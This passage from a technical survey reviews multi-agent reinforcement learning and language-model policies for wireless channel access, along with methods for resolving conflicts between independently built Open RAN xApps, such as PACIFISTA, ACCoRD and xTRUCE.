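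Naparstek and Cohen also used a shared policy to avoid jamming. Selfish radios that outnumber the channels can jam them, as in the access game without a collision penalty. In their method, which they call *common training*, the learner evaluates a policy as if every radio followed it. If ten radios divide evenly between two channels and each transmits 90% of the time, each succeeds in 0.009% of slots. If each instead transmits in 20% of slots on a random channel, it succeeds in 7.7%, so common training favours transmitting less often. The probability of reaching a jammed equilibrium tends to zero as the number of radios grows.

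Their network has a long short-term memory layer, which carries a summary of earlier slots forward. Channel throughput was up to twice that of slotted ALOHA with ideal transmission probabilities. In about 80% of simulated runs, the radios reached a Pareto-optimal joint policy, meaning that no radio could gain without another losing. Channel capture is also Pareto-optimal, so this result is little evidence of fairness.

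### When old experience misleads

Deep Q-learning usually trains many times on stored experience, a technique called experience replay. With several learners, an old sample reflects policies the other agents no longer follow. Naparstek and Cohen therefore trained only on episodes from the current round. Liang, Ye and Li (2019), who studied links between vehicles in *Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the old samples but attached a *fingerprint* to each, consisting of the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. These two numbers roughly indicate how far the other agents' training had progressed, so the Q-network can learn different values for early and late stages of that training.

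Recent studies of learned access protocols mostly use PPO, the single-agent method underlying MAPPO. PPO discards experience after a few updates, so it has less need to record when that experience was collected. Value decomposition methods still rely on replay, which reduces the amount of new data they need.

### How symbols acquire a meaning

In a cellular network, devices and the base station coordinate through short control messages, such as requests to send, grants and acknowledgements. Standards normally define what each message means. Valcarce and Hoydis (2021), in *Toward Joint Learning of Optimal MAC Signaling and Wireless Channel Access*, trained radios to learn signalling and channel access together. MAC stands for medium access control, the rules for who transmits when. Mota, Valcarce and colleagues later gave the base station and devices symbols with no agreed meaning.

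*LLM4MAC* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2025) uses a small version of this task. In each slot, a device can transmit a packet, delete one from its buffer or do nothing. It also sends one of two symbols to the base station and receives one of three. The common reward is +1.5 when a new packet arrives and −1.5 when a device deletes a packet that has not arrived.

Only the base station knows which packets have arrived. Suppose that, by chance, it sends symbol 2 slightly more often after a successful reception. Deleting a packet after symbol 2 is then safer than deleting one after any other symbol, so the devices learn to do so. The base station then does worse if it sends symbol 2 at any other time, so the symbol becomes an acknowledgement. Symbol 1 or 3 would have worked just as well, so the agents are again choosing among equally good conventions.

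### Language models as access policies

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so a base station's policy built for five devices cannot take input about a sixth. LLM4MAC describes the situation in text instead, and a longer text can describe more devices. The language model Flan-T5 assigns a probability to each permitted action, and PPO adjusts the model according to the rewards.

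In simulations with two to five devices and episodes of 24 slots, LLM4MAC had higher throughput than a hand-designed protocol, a language model without reinforcement learning, and two conventional methods with learned signals, MAPPO and MADDPG (another method with central critics). Agents without signalling did worst. The prompts also state each device's identity and role, and removing this information cut throughput by 22.5% with two devices and by about 50% with five, as expected if identical agents struggle to take turns.

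One model at the base station makes the decisions for every device, using the devices' own observations, so control is central in operation as well as in training. A base station that already has every device's buffer status could simply schedule their transmissions.

*LLM-Empowered Agentic MAC Protocols* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) models the network as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. As leader, the base station proposes which device should use each block of spectrum. Each device then makes its own choice based on the proposal, its buffer and its channel quality. The base station's reward combines average throughput with Jain's index, while a device's reward combines its success rate with how closely it followed the proposal. The policies are Llama 3 models with about a billion parameters, one for the base station and one that all devices share.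 A filter sets the probability of invalid outputs to zero.

The models trained with three to five devices. The table shows the throughput of other methods as a percentage of these models' throughput, calculated from the reported gains.

| Method | Training | 5 devices, heavy traffic | 8 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA-type rule that backs off after collisions | None | 55% | 25% |
| MAPPO, retrained | On each network size | 68% | 54% |
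| G-MAC, designed for varying numbers | On 5 devices | 72% | 72% |
| MAPPO, not retrained | On one scenario | Not stated | 6% |

Retraining MAPPO for eight devices did not close the gap, so generalising to new numbers of devices does not fully explain the language models' advantage. Pretraining seems to help, because a transformer of the same general type that started from random weights did worse. The much smaller GPT-2 performed about as well as Llama, so model size mattered little. The table does not include a conventional scheduler that grants each block to one device, which would be the natural baseline when the base station receives buffer reports.

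Devices that decided for themselves delivered about 25% more data per block than in the closest comparison, where they had to obey the learned proposals. This is presumably because a device has better information about its current channel and buffer than the base station does.

Tan and colleagues also prove that learning converges, but only if it starts near an equilibrium and the agents affect each other weakly there. They explain that these conditions describe a network in which the base station's proposals have already removed persistent overlaps. The theorem therefore does not show that the agents will reach such an arrangement.

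### When the messages get lost

Both language-model studies put control messages on dedicated channels and apply transmission errors only to data. Hu and Krishnamachari studied learned messages that compete for a channel. Their agents play grid games, so the results concern communication between agents, not spectrum access. In one game, four agents search a 10 × 10 grid for a target. Messages may collide, fade or be blocked by obstacles.

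| Method | Steps until all agents reach the target |
|---|---|
| QMIX without messages | 25.0 |
| QMIX with TarMAC, an existing message system | 43.0 |
| CLOVER's agents with QMIX's mixing network | 21.4 |
| CLOVER | 19.7 |

Agents that communicated using TarMAC did worse than agents that didn't communicate at all. TarMAC assumes reliable delivery, and erratic messages probably made the value estimates less stable. CLOVER, Hu and Krishnamachari's method, treats delivery as part of the environment. Messages sent in one step arrive in the next, each agent adds up the encoded messages it received, and the agents learn when to transmit. During training, the mixing network is also given information about which messages arrived, so the credit an agent receives can depend on whether its messages reached its teammates.

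Hu and Krishnamachari stress the value of this mixing network, but it accounts for only 1.7 of the 5.3 steps that CLOVER saves over silent QMIX. The rest comes from letting agents send messages and from handling those messages better. In a version with three agents, CLOVER's agents transmitted in about 65% of steps and did about as well as agents that always transmitted. CLOVER's agents transmitted less often when the channel had less capacity.

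### Coordinating only when agents interact

Devices that are far apart have little useful information to exchange. Bozkus and Mitra therefore limit coordination to certain states in *A Multi-Agent Multi-Environment Mixed Q-Learning for Partially Decentralized Wireless Network Optimization* (2024) and *Generative Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Policy Optimization* (2025). In their method, M-MEMQ, moving transmitters choose which base station to connect to. Each transmitter measures the total signal strength from the others. If at least one measurement exceeds a threshold, the state counts as coordinated.

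In an uncoordinated state, every transmitter updates its own Q-table, and the joint value is the sum of the individual values. This is VDN's formula, in a setting where it is a reasonable approximation because the agents barely affect each other. In a coordinated state, the procedure has four steps:

1. Each transmitter uses its signal measurement to estimate where the others are, and sends the estimate's probability to a leader.
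2. The leader adopts the most confident estimate and broadcasts a joint action.
3. The transmitters carry out their parts and report their costs and Q-values.
4. The leader updates a joint Q-table.

Each transmitter also trains in a synthetic environment to learn faster. It estimates the probabilities of moving from one state to another, then raises the matrix of these probabilities to a power such as 2 or 3 to get the transition probabilities over that many steps.

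With two transmitters, about 35% of states were coordinated at the threshold that minimised classification errors. The information exchanged grows linearly with the number of transmitters. In the 2025 simulations, the policy error was up to 55% lower than for fully decentralised methods and 35% lower than for a jointly trained deep Q-network, and it was within 10% of a fully centralised method's error. In the 2024 paper, the error was 20% above that of a centralised benchmark, but that benchmark was a different algorithm.

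Policy error here is the share of joint states in which the learned action differs from the best one. It does not measure how much a wrong action reduces throughput. The convergence theorems cover only uncoordinated states, where the problem is easiest. The memory needed for the leader's joint table is another obstacle. Five transmitters on the paper's 51 × 51 grid have about 10¹⁷ joint positions, before counting signal levels. Bozkus and Mitra leave this problem to a separate method that merges similar states.

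### Choosing in sequence

Having radios move one at a time also separates those that would otherwise keep switching together. *Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (Le, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential choices to make a large allocation problem manageable. The paper considers networks that combine terrestrial base stations with non-terrestrial ones, which can include satellites, but its simulation uses two ground stations and a drone flying at 200 metres.

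A station that can assign each of its 80 subchannels to one of ten users or leave it unused has 11⁸⁰ possible assignments, or about 2 × 10⁸³. Le and colleagues divide each station's subchannels into blocks of 40, with one agent per block. A station's agents act in order, and each observes the approximate rate every user has already obtained from the earlier blocks. Later agents can then help users who are still below the minimum of 2 Mbps.

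Agents within a station don't interfere with each other, so the sequence solves only the problem of meeting shared targets. Interference arises between stations that use the same block. Agents at different stations choose at the same time and learn to avoid interference through a common reward.

Each station splits its power equally among its blocks, so choices on one block can't change the rates on another. Le and colleagues prove that solving the blocks separately is then as good as solving them together, as long as every user gets its minimum rate. But a station can't move power from a poor block to a good one, and the proof doesn't cover cases where meeting the minimum rates requires a compromise.

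Plain MAPPO and independent PPO learned with 80 subchannels per station but failed with 160 and 320. The sequential method kept improving at both larger sizes and rarely violated the minimum rate.

### What survives deployment

Several designs let a policy handle a changing number of devices. Naparstek and Cohen's network has 2K + 2 inputs for K channels, however many radios there are. The language models take a longer prompt when there are more devices. Le and colleagues reserve places for a maximum number of users and flag those present.

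A policy that can run in a new situation may still perform poorly there. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of spectrum blocks from three to eight, MAPPO without retraining delivered less than before, despite the extra capacity. Its Jain's fairness index fell below 0.6 with five devices, the number it had trained on, so a change in the number of devices cannot be the whole explanation. Different traffic may also have contributed.

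Le and colleagues tested their policies on 30 simulated minutes of users arriving, walking about and leaving. The sequential method had the highest throughput and kept violations low. New users arrived at each station at one, three or five per minute and stayed for three minutes on average, which gives about 3, 9 or 15 active users. These numbers were within the training range, which went up to 20 users. The language models' test with eight devices departed further from its training conditions, but each study used its own simulator, so the scores are not comparable.

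Traffic patterns can change too. In the Stackelberg simulations with five devices, making two of them send in bursts raised the average delay from 2.95 to 4.17 slots and the 95th-percentile delay from 6 to 10 slots. When half of all data blocks failed at random, throughput fell to slightly less than half its error-free level, while Jain's index stayed above 0.92.

A device trained elsewhere is a harder case, and none of these experiments includes one. In LLM4MAC's task, three downlink symbols can be matched to three meanings in six ways, and two uplink symbols to two meanings in two ways, which gives 12 possible vocabularies. If all 12 are equally likely, a device from another training run has a 1/12 chance of sharing the network's vocabulary. A standard could fix the meanings, but then the agents could not invent their own. Devices that learn only from their own packets and what they sense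 on the channel, as in KISS, have no vocabulary to match.

Continued learning makes the environment non-stationary again, and even a centrally trained update can cause conflicts if it does not reach all devices at once. Suppose the old policy puts device A on channel 1 and device B on channel 2, and an equally good new policy swaps them. If only A has downloaded the update, both transmit on channel 2 and every packet is lost. Infrequent updates, as in Naparstek and Cohen's design, make such mismatches rare but do not prevent them. Tan and colleagues plan to study whether the behaviour of language-model policies drifts when operators repeatedly compress a large model into a smaller one and deploy it on devices.

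## Separately built controllers in one network

Devices that train together usually share a goal. But the control programs in a mobile network may come from rival firms and use the same base stations to pursue conflicting goals, such as saving energy and raising throughput.

Open RAN divides this control between two platforms. The near-real-time controller hosts xApps, which measure the network and act on it every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time controller hosts slower programs, called rApps, which turn the operator's aims into policies for the xApps. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) counts more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell. An rApp may reset a parameter once an hour while an xApp adjusts the same one every second. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites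 industry analysts as saying that more than 50 independent vendors are building commercial xApps and rApps.

### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance, the consortium that writes the specifications, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts.

In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tested two xApps on a testbed, one meant to raise throughput and the other to save energy. Both decided how many of a cell's 50 resource blocks (small units of spectrum) one group of users should get. When each ran alone, the throughput xApp delivered a median of about 4 Mbps, and the energy saver kept the allocation to about 5 blocks. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the throughput xApp delivered alone, and the network used more blocks than under the energy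 saver alone.

In an indirect conflict, the programs set different parameters that affect the same result. For example, one xApp adjusts handover settings to reduce dropped calls, while another tilts an antenna to improve coverage, which also changes the rate of dropped calls.

In an implicit conflict, the link between the controllers' actions is visible only in the results. Wadud and colleagues describe a load balancer that moves users out of a crowded cell while an energy saver lowers the transmit power of the neighbouring cells. The users arrive in cells with weak signals, and more handovers fail.

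Researchers distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts in different ways. Brach del Prever and colleagues call a conflict indirect if the dependency can be observed and implicit if it can't, so an implicit conflict becomes indirect once somebody discovers the link. In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a conflict implicit if one program's parameter changes another program's parameter, as when a cell's bandwidth determines how many resource blocks it has.

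### How two sensible rules form a loop

Suppose cells A and B have equal capacity and each runs at 45% load. An energy saver switches one cell off whenever the other could carry all the traffic at a load of at most 95%. A load balancer evens out the loads whenever they differ by more than 20 percentage points, and a handover request wakes a sleeping cell.

1. The combined load is 90%, so the energy saver moves B's users to A and switches B off.
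2. A now carries 90% and B nothing, so the load balancer sends half of the users back, which wakes B.
3. Both cells carry 45% again, and the energy saver switches B off.

The energy saver or the load balancer alone would settle after one move. Together they keep acting at any combined load above 20% and up to 95%. If each acts once every 10 seconds, 5 seconds after the other, a network with 90 identical users performs 90 handovers every 10 seconds. B is on half the time, so the energy saver saves half the energy it would save alone, and the load balancer keeps the loads even only half the time.

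A fixed priority stops the loop, but at the expense of one of the aims. If the load balancer always has priority, both cells stay on even at night, when one could easily carry the traffic. Other remedies are meant to reach a better compromise, but they need more information.

| Remedy | What it must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priorities | A ranking of the programs | The higher-ranked request wins |
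| Joint training | The partners' intended actions | Nothing in general |
| Testing before deployment | How each program behaves in a test network | Predicted harm below a limit, in the tested conditions |
| Causal analysis | Past settings and results, and whatever influenced both | Correct average effects, if no influence is missing |
| Digital twin | An accurate simulation of the live network | The best available compromise while the twin is accurate |
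| Learned arbiter | Feedback from many past conflicts | Nothing in general |
| Arbiter with a safety rule | The network's state, its limits and a safe fallback | Every action meets the modelled limits |

### Why rival vendors may not train together

*Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)* (2022) trains two xApps together, one for power and one for resource blocks. Each xApp sends its intended action to the other, whose deep Q-network takes it as an input. In simulation, this raised throughput and reduced packet loss compared with xApps that did not share their intended actions.

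Brach del Prever et al. and Sharma et al. both object that this requires cooperation between vendors, who normally train and publish their programs separately. A vendor would have to expose its program's decisions to a competitor, and might have to retrain it whenever a partner released an update. Twenty xApps form 190 pairs that could affect each other. Another proposal merges several trained xApps into one program, but Sharma et al. doubt that this extends to xApps with different inputs and actions.

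### Predicting conflicts before deployment

PACIFISTA needs no cooperation between vendors. It runs programs in a test network under various conditions and records how often each parameter and performance measure takes each value. It then builds a graph showing which programs affect the same quantities. To estimate how severe a conflict is likely to be, it calculates statistical distances between the recorded distributions. One such distance is the area between two cumulative distributions. If one xApp always assigned 5 blocks and another always assigned 40, the area would be 35 blocks.

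In experiments with real xApps on Colosseum, a large radio network emulator, even xApps with similar goals reduced users' throughput by 16%. Conflicting goals reduced performance by up to 30%. An operator can set a limit on the predicted loss and refuse combinations of xApps that exceed it. But the severity of a conflict depends on conditions. When traffic is light, a throughput xApp and an energy-saving xApp may both assign few blocks, so a permanent ban would keep them apart even when they could safely run together. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) extends the method to predict how much a conflict will reduce performance.

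Sharma and colleagues estimate the effect of each setting from network data. They train a model to predict performance from the settings and use it to find settings that influence the same performance measure. They then estimate how much performance would change if an xApp changed one setting and left the others alone.

Simply comparing performance across settings could give a wrong estimate of a setting's effect. Cells with more resource blocks may have higher throughput partly because they also have more bandwidth, so the analysis compares cases with the same bandwidth. On a live network, xApps also choose settings in response to traffic, and traffic directly affects performance. If the data omit traffic, the analysis may wrongly attribute congestion to a setting that was meant to relieve it.

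The simulation avoided much of this difficulty by choosing settings at random, with no xApps making decisions. It had one base station, one user and four parameters. Its single cell also could not reproduce the loop between an energy saver and a load balancer, which needs at least two cells.

### When the digital twin is wrong

A digital twin is a simulation of the live network that an arbiter can use to try out actions first. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, tested what happens when the twin no longer matches the network. In their seven-cell simulator, an energy saver asks for a transmit power of 10 dBm (10 milliwatts) in the central cell, and a coverage xApp asks for 46 dBm (about 40 watts). The arbiter chooses among 21 evenly spaced values in this range, to maximise

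$$U = \text{throughput} - w \times \text{power in watts},$$

where w is the price that the operator puts on energy.

The arbiter tracks a moving average of the difference between predicted and measured utility. While this average is below 1, the arbiter uses the twin's recommendation. Otherwise, it returns to the setting with the highest utility measured so far. The table shows the average loss relative to the best setting, as a share of the range between the best and worst settings, for 20 random layouts, seven energy prices and six levels of error in the twin.

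| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Arbiter that checks the twin | 0.017 |
| Always obey the energy saver | 0.046 |
| Always use the midpoint in dBm | 0.053 |
| Always trust the twin | 0.159 |
| Always obey the coverage xApp | 0.665 |

Always relying on the twin did worse than ignoring it and following the energy saver. With w = 0.1 and a 10 dB error in the twin's values for neighbouring cells' power, throughput was about 53 Mbps when always relying on the twin and 64 Mbps with the check.

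The check depends on the twin being accurate during the first ten steps, when the arbiter finds its fallback, and on the best setting changing slowly. The arbiter also keeps the highest utility ever measured, so one lucky measurement could mislead it, just as one lucky reward could mislead the optimistic learners. The experiment could not reveal this weakness because it read utilities from precomputed curves with no random variation from step to step. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the threshold of 1 using the same runs on which they report results.

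### An arbiter that learns to say no

In *ACCoRD* (May 2026), Adamczyk and Kliks trained a neural network to resolve conflicts between two xApps in a simulator with eight base stations. One xApp tunes how readily phones change cells, and the other shifts the boundaries between cells to balance load. The neural network can accept a conflicting request, raise or lower the value by one step, or reject the request and make the xApp wait 10 seconds. Its reward depends on changes in the numbers of lost connections, blocked calls and needless back-and-forth handovers.

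Adamczyk and Kliks trained the arbiter for 10,000 simulated seconds, then tested it on 36 random placements of users. The penalty in the table adds 0.4 for each lost connection or blocked call and 0.05 for each back-and-forth handover.

| Method | 57 users | 76 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitration | 303 | 424 | 583 |
| Load balancer has priority | 330 | 449 | 603 |
| Handover xApp has priority | 292 | 413 | 569 |
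| ACCoRD | 298 | 403 | 550 |

The wrong fixed priority performed worse than no arbitration. The right one performed slightly better than ACCoRD in the smallest network, but ACCoRD's penalty was 2–3% lower in the two larger networks.

In one run that Adamczyk and Kliks examined closely, the arbiter rejected every conflicting request in nearly 64% of conflicts, and always rejected changes to the cell boundaries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from not changing the network. The comparison lacks a useful baseline, a rule that rejects all conflicting requests. The penalty also omits any throughput gains or energy savings the rejected requests might have brought.

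Because intervening in a conflict may have its own drawbacks, *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) proposes weighing the loss from leaving the conflict unmanaged against those drawbacks and the loss that would remain. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) tests a related filter in a simulator. The filter intervened 30% less often than a fixed-priority rule and improved the performance measures involved.

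### What the xTRUCE proof covers

*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, August 2026) takes direct control away from the xApps. An xApp can only submit targets, such as a data rate or an energy limit, and an arbiter chooses the action. The arbiter must always respect physical limits and the operator's rules, but it may relax the xApps' targets.

The arbiter meets targets in order of priority. Suppose a cell can carry 10 Mbps, a protected user has a target of 8 Mbps and the other users have a combined target of 6 Mbps. If the protected user has priority, it gets 8 Mbps and the others share 2 Mbps. If both targets have equal priority, the arbiter minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls, so both allocations fall 2 Mbps short of their targets.

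The way the arbiter selects actions guarantees that every action meets the modelled limits and rules, however bad the xApps' proposals are. If the calculation finishes in time, the arbiter checks the result and uses it. Otherwise it falls back on a checked standby action, then on the previous action if that is still safe, and finally on a conservative baseline action.

The guarantee therefore assumes that the baseline is always safe, so a safe action must always exist. This assumption fails if a protected user's signal fades so badly that no setting can deliver the promised 2 Mbps. The simulations included only layouts in which the promised rates were reachable. The arbiter also needs information about the network's state, and it treats the interference measured in the previous period as constant.

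Two theorems cover the quality of the decisions:

- If the first stage of the calculation finishes, no safe action can reduce the shortfall in one priority class without increasing it in a higher one. The final action stays within a chosen tolerance of these smallest shortfalls.
- In the specific multi-cell model that Xia and colleagues study, the calculation is convex once the arbiter has fixed which cells are on and which users they serve. The arbiter can then report exactly how much each limit is costing, provided that the tolerance is positive and every protected user could get slightly more than its promised rate.

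Both theorems concern one decision at a time, so they do not show that xApps will settle if they keep revising their targets. The system does not cover conflicts between rApps.

The simulation had four cells, 20 users and four xApps, one each for service quality, energy, interference and load. Xia and colleagues compared xTRUCE with carrying out the requests directly and with clipping them to the physical limits. xTRUCE never broke a limit or let a protected user fall below 2 Mbps, even as they corrupted more of the proposals. Clipping left at least one protected user below that rate in 65–92% of periods. The gap is wide because neither baseline takes the promised rates into account. Removing only the priorities from xTRUCE raised the protected users' shortfall to no more than about 0.1 Mbps.

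They also tested xTRUCE over the air with one cell and four commercial 5G modules, controlling only resource blocks. The calculation missed its deadline of 0.1 seconds in 10.7% of 540 periods, and the arbiter used a safe fallback each time. In simulations with six cells and 30 users, it used the fallback in 29% of periods. The network stays within its limits during a fallback, but the theorem about priorities no longer applies.

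### Learning beneath an arbiter

An arbiter that follows a fixed rule is part of an xApp's environment. It doesn't create non-stationarity by itself, and it can reduce non-stationarity by limiting how quickly other xApps change the network. For example, if ACCoRD always rejects changes to the cell boundaries, the handover xApp has one less changing quantity to adapt to.

An arbiter that is still learning adds another source of change. Adamczyk and Kliks chose a training method with small policy updates because the uncoordinated xApps already made the arbiter's environment highly non-stationary. The same problem exists in the other direction. Suppose an xApp asks for more power, which would earn a reward of 1, while leaving the power unchanged earns 0.5. If the arbiter rejects the request with probability ρ and the xApp doesn't know when this happens, it learns the value

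$$Q = (1-\rho)\times 1 + \rho \times 0.5.$$

When the arbiter rejects 64% of requests (ρ = 0.64), the request appears to be worth 0.68. If the arbiter later rejects only 20%, the apparent value rises to 0.9, even though no other xApp has changed its policy.

Hidden rejections also slow learning. At ρ = 0.64, the apparent advantage of the request shrinks from 0.5 to 0.18, so with the same noise the xApp needs nearly eight times as many trials to detect it. A Q-learning xApp can avoid this problem if the arbiter reports which action it carried out, because the xApp can then update the estimate for that action.

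Reports can also help xApps choose realistic targets. Xia and colleagues connected two language models to xTRUCE as xApps and gave them infeasible initial targets. The models missed their targets in 24% and 29% of rounds when they received detailed reports on shortfalls and limits, compared with 79% and 82% when the feedback was only whether they had met the target.

A learning xApp might also learn to overstate its target to get a larger share of capacity. Suppose two xApps with equal priority each need 7 Mbps from a cell that can carry 10. If both submit their true needs as targets, xTRUCE's rule gives each of them 5. If one submits 9 instead, both fall 3 short of their targets, so the one that overstated gets 6 and the other gets 4. The safety guarantee still holds, but it does not protect the xApp that submitted its true need. Xia and colleagues' experiments did not train xApps by reinforcement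 learning beneath the arbiter, so they do not show how common such behaviour would be.

### Language models that choose the xApps

*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the earlier decision of which xApps to run. An operator submits a request, such as keeping video users above 28 Mbps. One language-model agent decides whether to accept it and selects xApps from a catalogue. If the network then misses a target, a second agent looks for the cause and the first tries again, up to ten attempts in total.

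The agents check for the O-RAN Alliance's three kinds of conflict and two others. In the first, two policies need the same xApp to behave differently. In the second, two requests cannot both be satisfied, whichever xApps the operator uses.

The simulated network had 300 users, 12 access points and four computing servers. Li, Wu and colleagues tested 17 xApps and 19 requests in ten cases, some with requests that the network could not meet. A case counts as compliant if the network meets its existing commitments and any new ones. The results for the language models are averages over five runs.

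| Method | Compliant cases out of 10 | New requests accepted | Attempts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.0 | 15.4 | 2.16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B without diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 | 3.28 |
| Qwen 72B | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.88 |
| Qwen 72B without diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Adapted causal analysis | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Adapted PACIFISTA, strict limit | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Compliance alone is a weak measure, because the network already met its existing service commitments at the start of each case, so rejecting every new request would score 10 out of 10. The number of accepted requests is more informative, and the language models accepted far more than the adapted methods. However, the language models could learn from failed attempts on the network, while the adapted methods had only one attempt. On a live network, each failure could cause poor service for the two-minute evaluation window. The diagnosis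 agent helped the weaker language model most.

Li, Wu and colleagues also ran the system on a live cell with two 5G modules and five xApps. The system limited one module to about 2 Mbps as requested, then rejected a later request to guarantee the same module 3 Mbps. This test shows that the software can control real equipment, but one cell with two users lacks most of the interactions that make orchestration difficult.

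### Operator trials in 2026

Operators are starting to test more AI in their networks. In September, *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026) reported that Orange was preparing to test Nokia's platform for gains in radio efficiency and for sharing computing power with other AI tasks. In November, *VodafoneThree preps AI-RAN trials with Nokia, Nvidia* (Le Maistre, 2026) reported similar preparations at a British operator. These plans are not evidence that arbitration between independently built xApps works at scale.

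The research firm SNS Telecom & Research, however, forecasts that spending on these controllers and their applications will grow by 40% a year through 2030 (RCR Wireless News, *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)*, 2026). It is less certain that the applications will come from many vendors. Blackman (2026), in *Tuesday (telco diary)*, writes that Open RAN is shifting from the promise of more suppliers towards standard interfaces, as operators weigh the cost and complexity of integration. An operator that buys most of its xApps from one supplier could ask that supplier to train them together, which would remove the main commercial obstacle to team learning.
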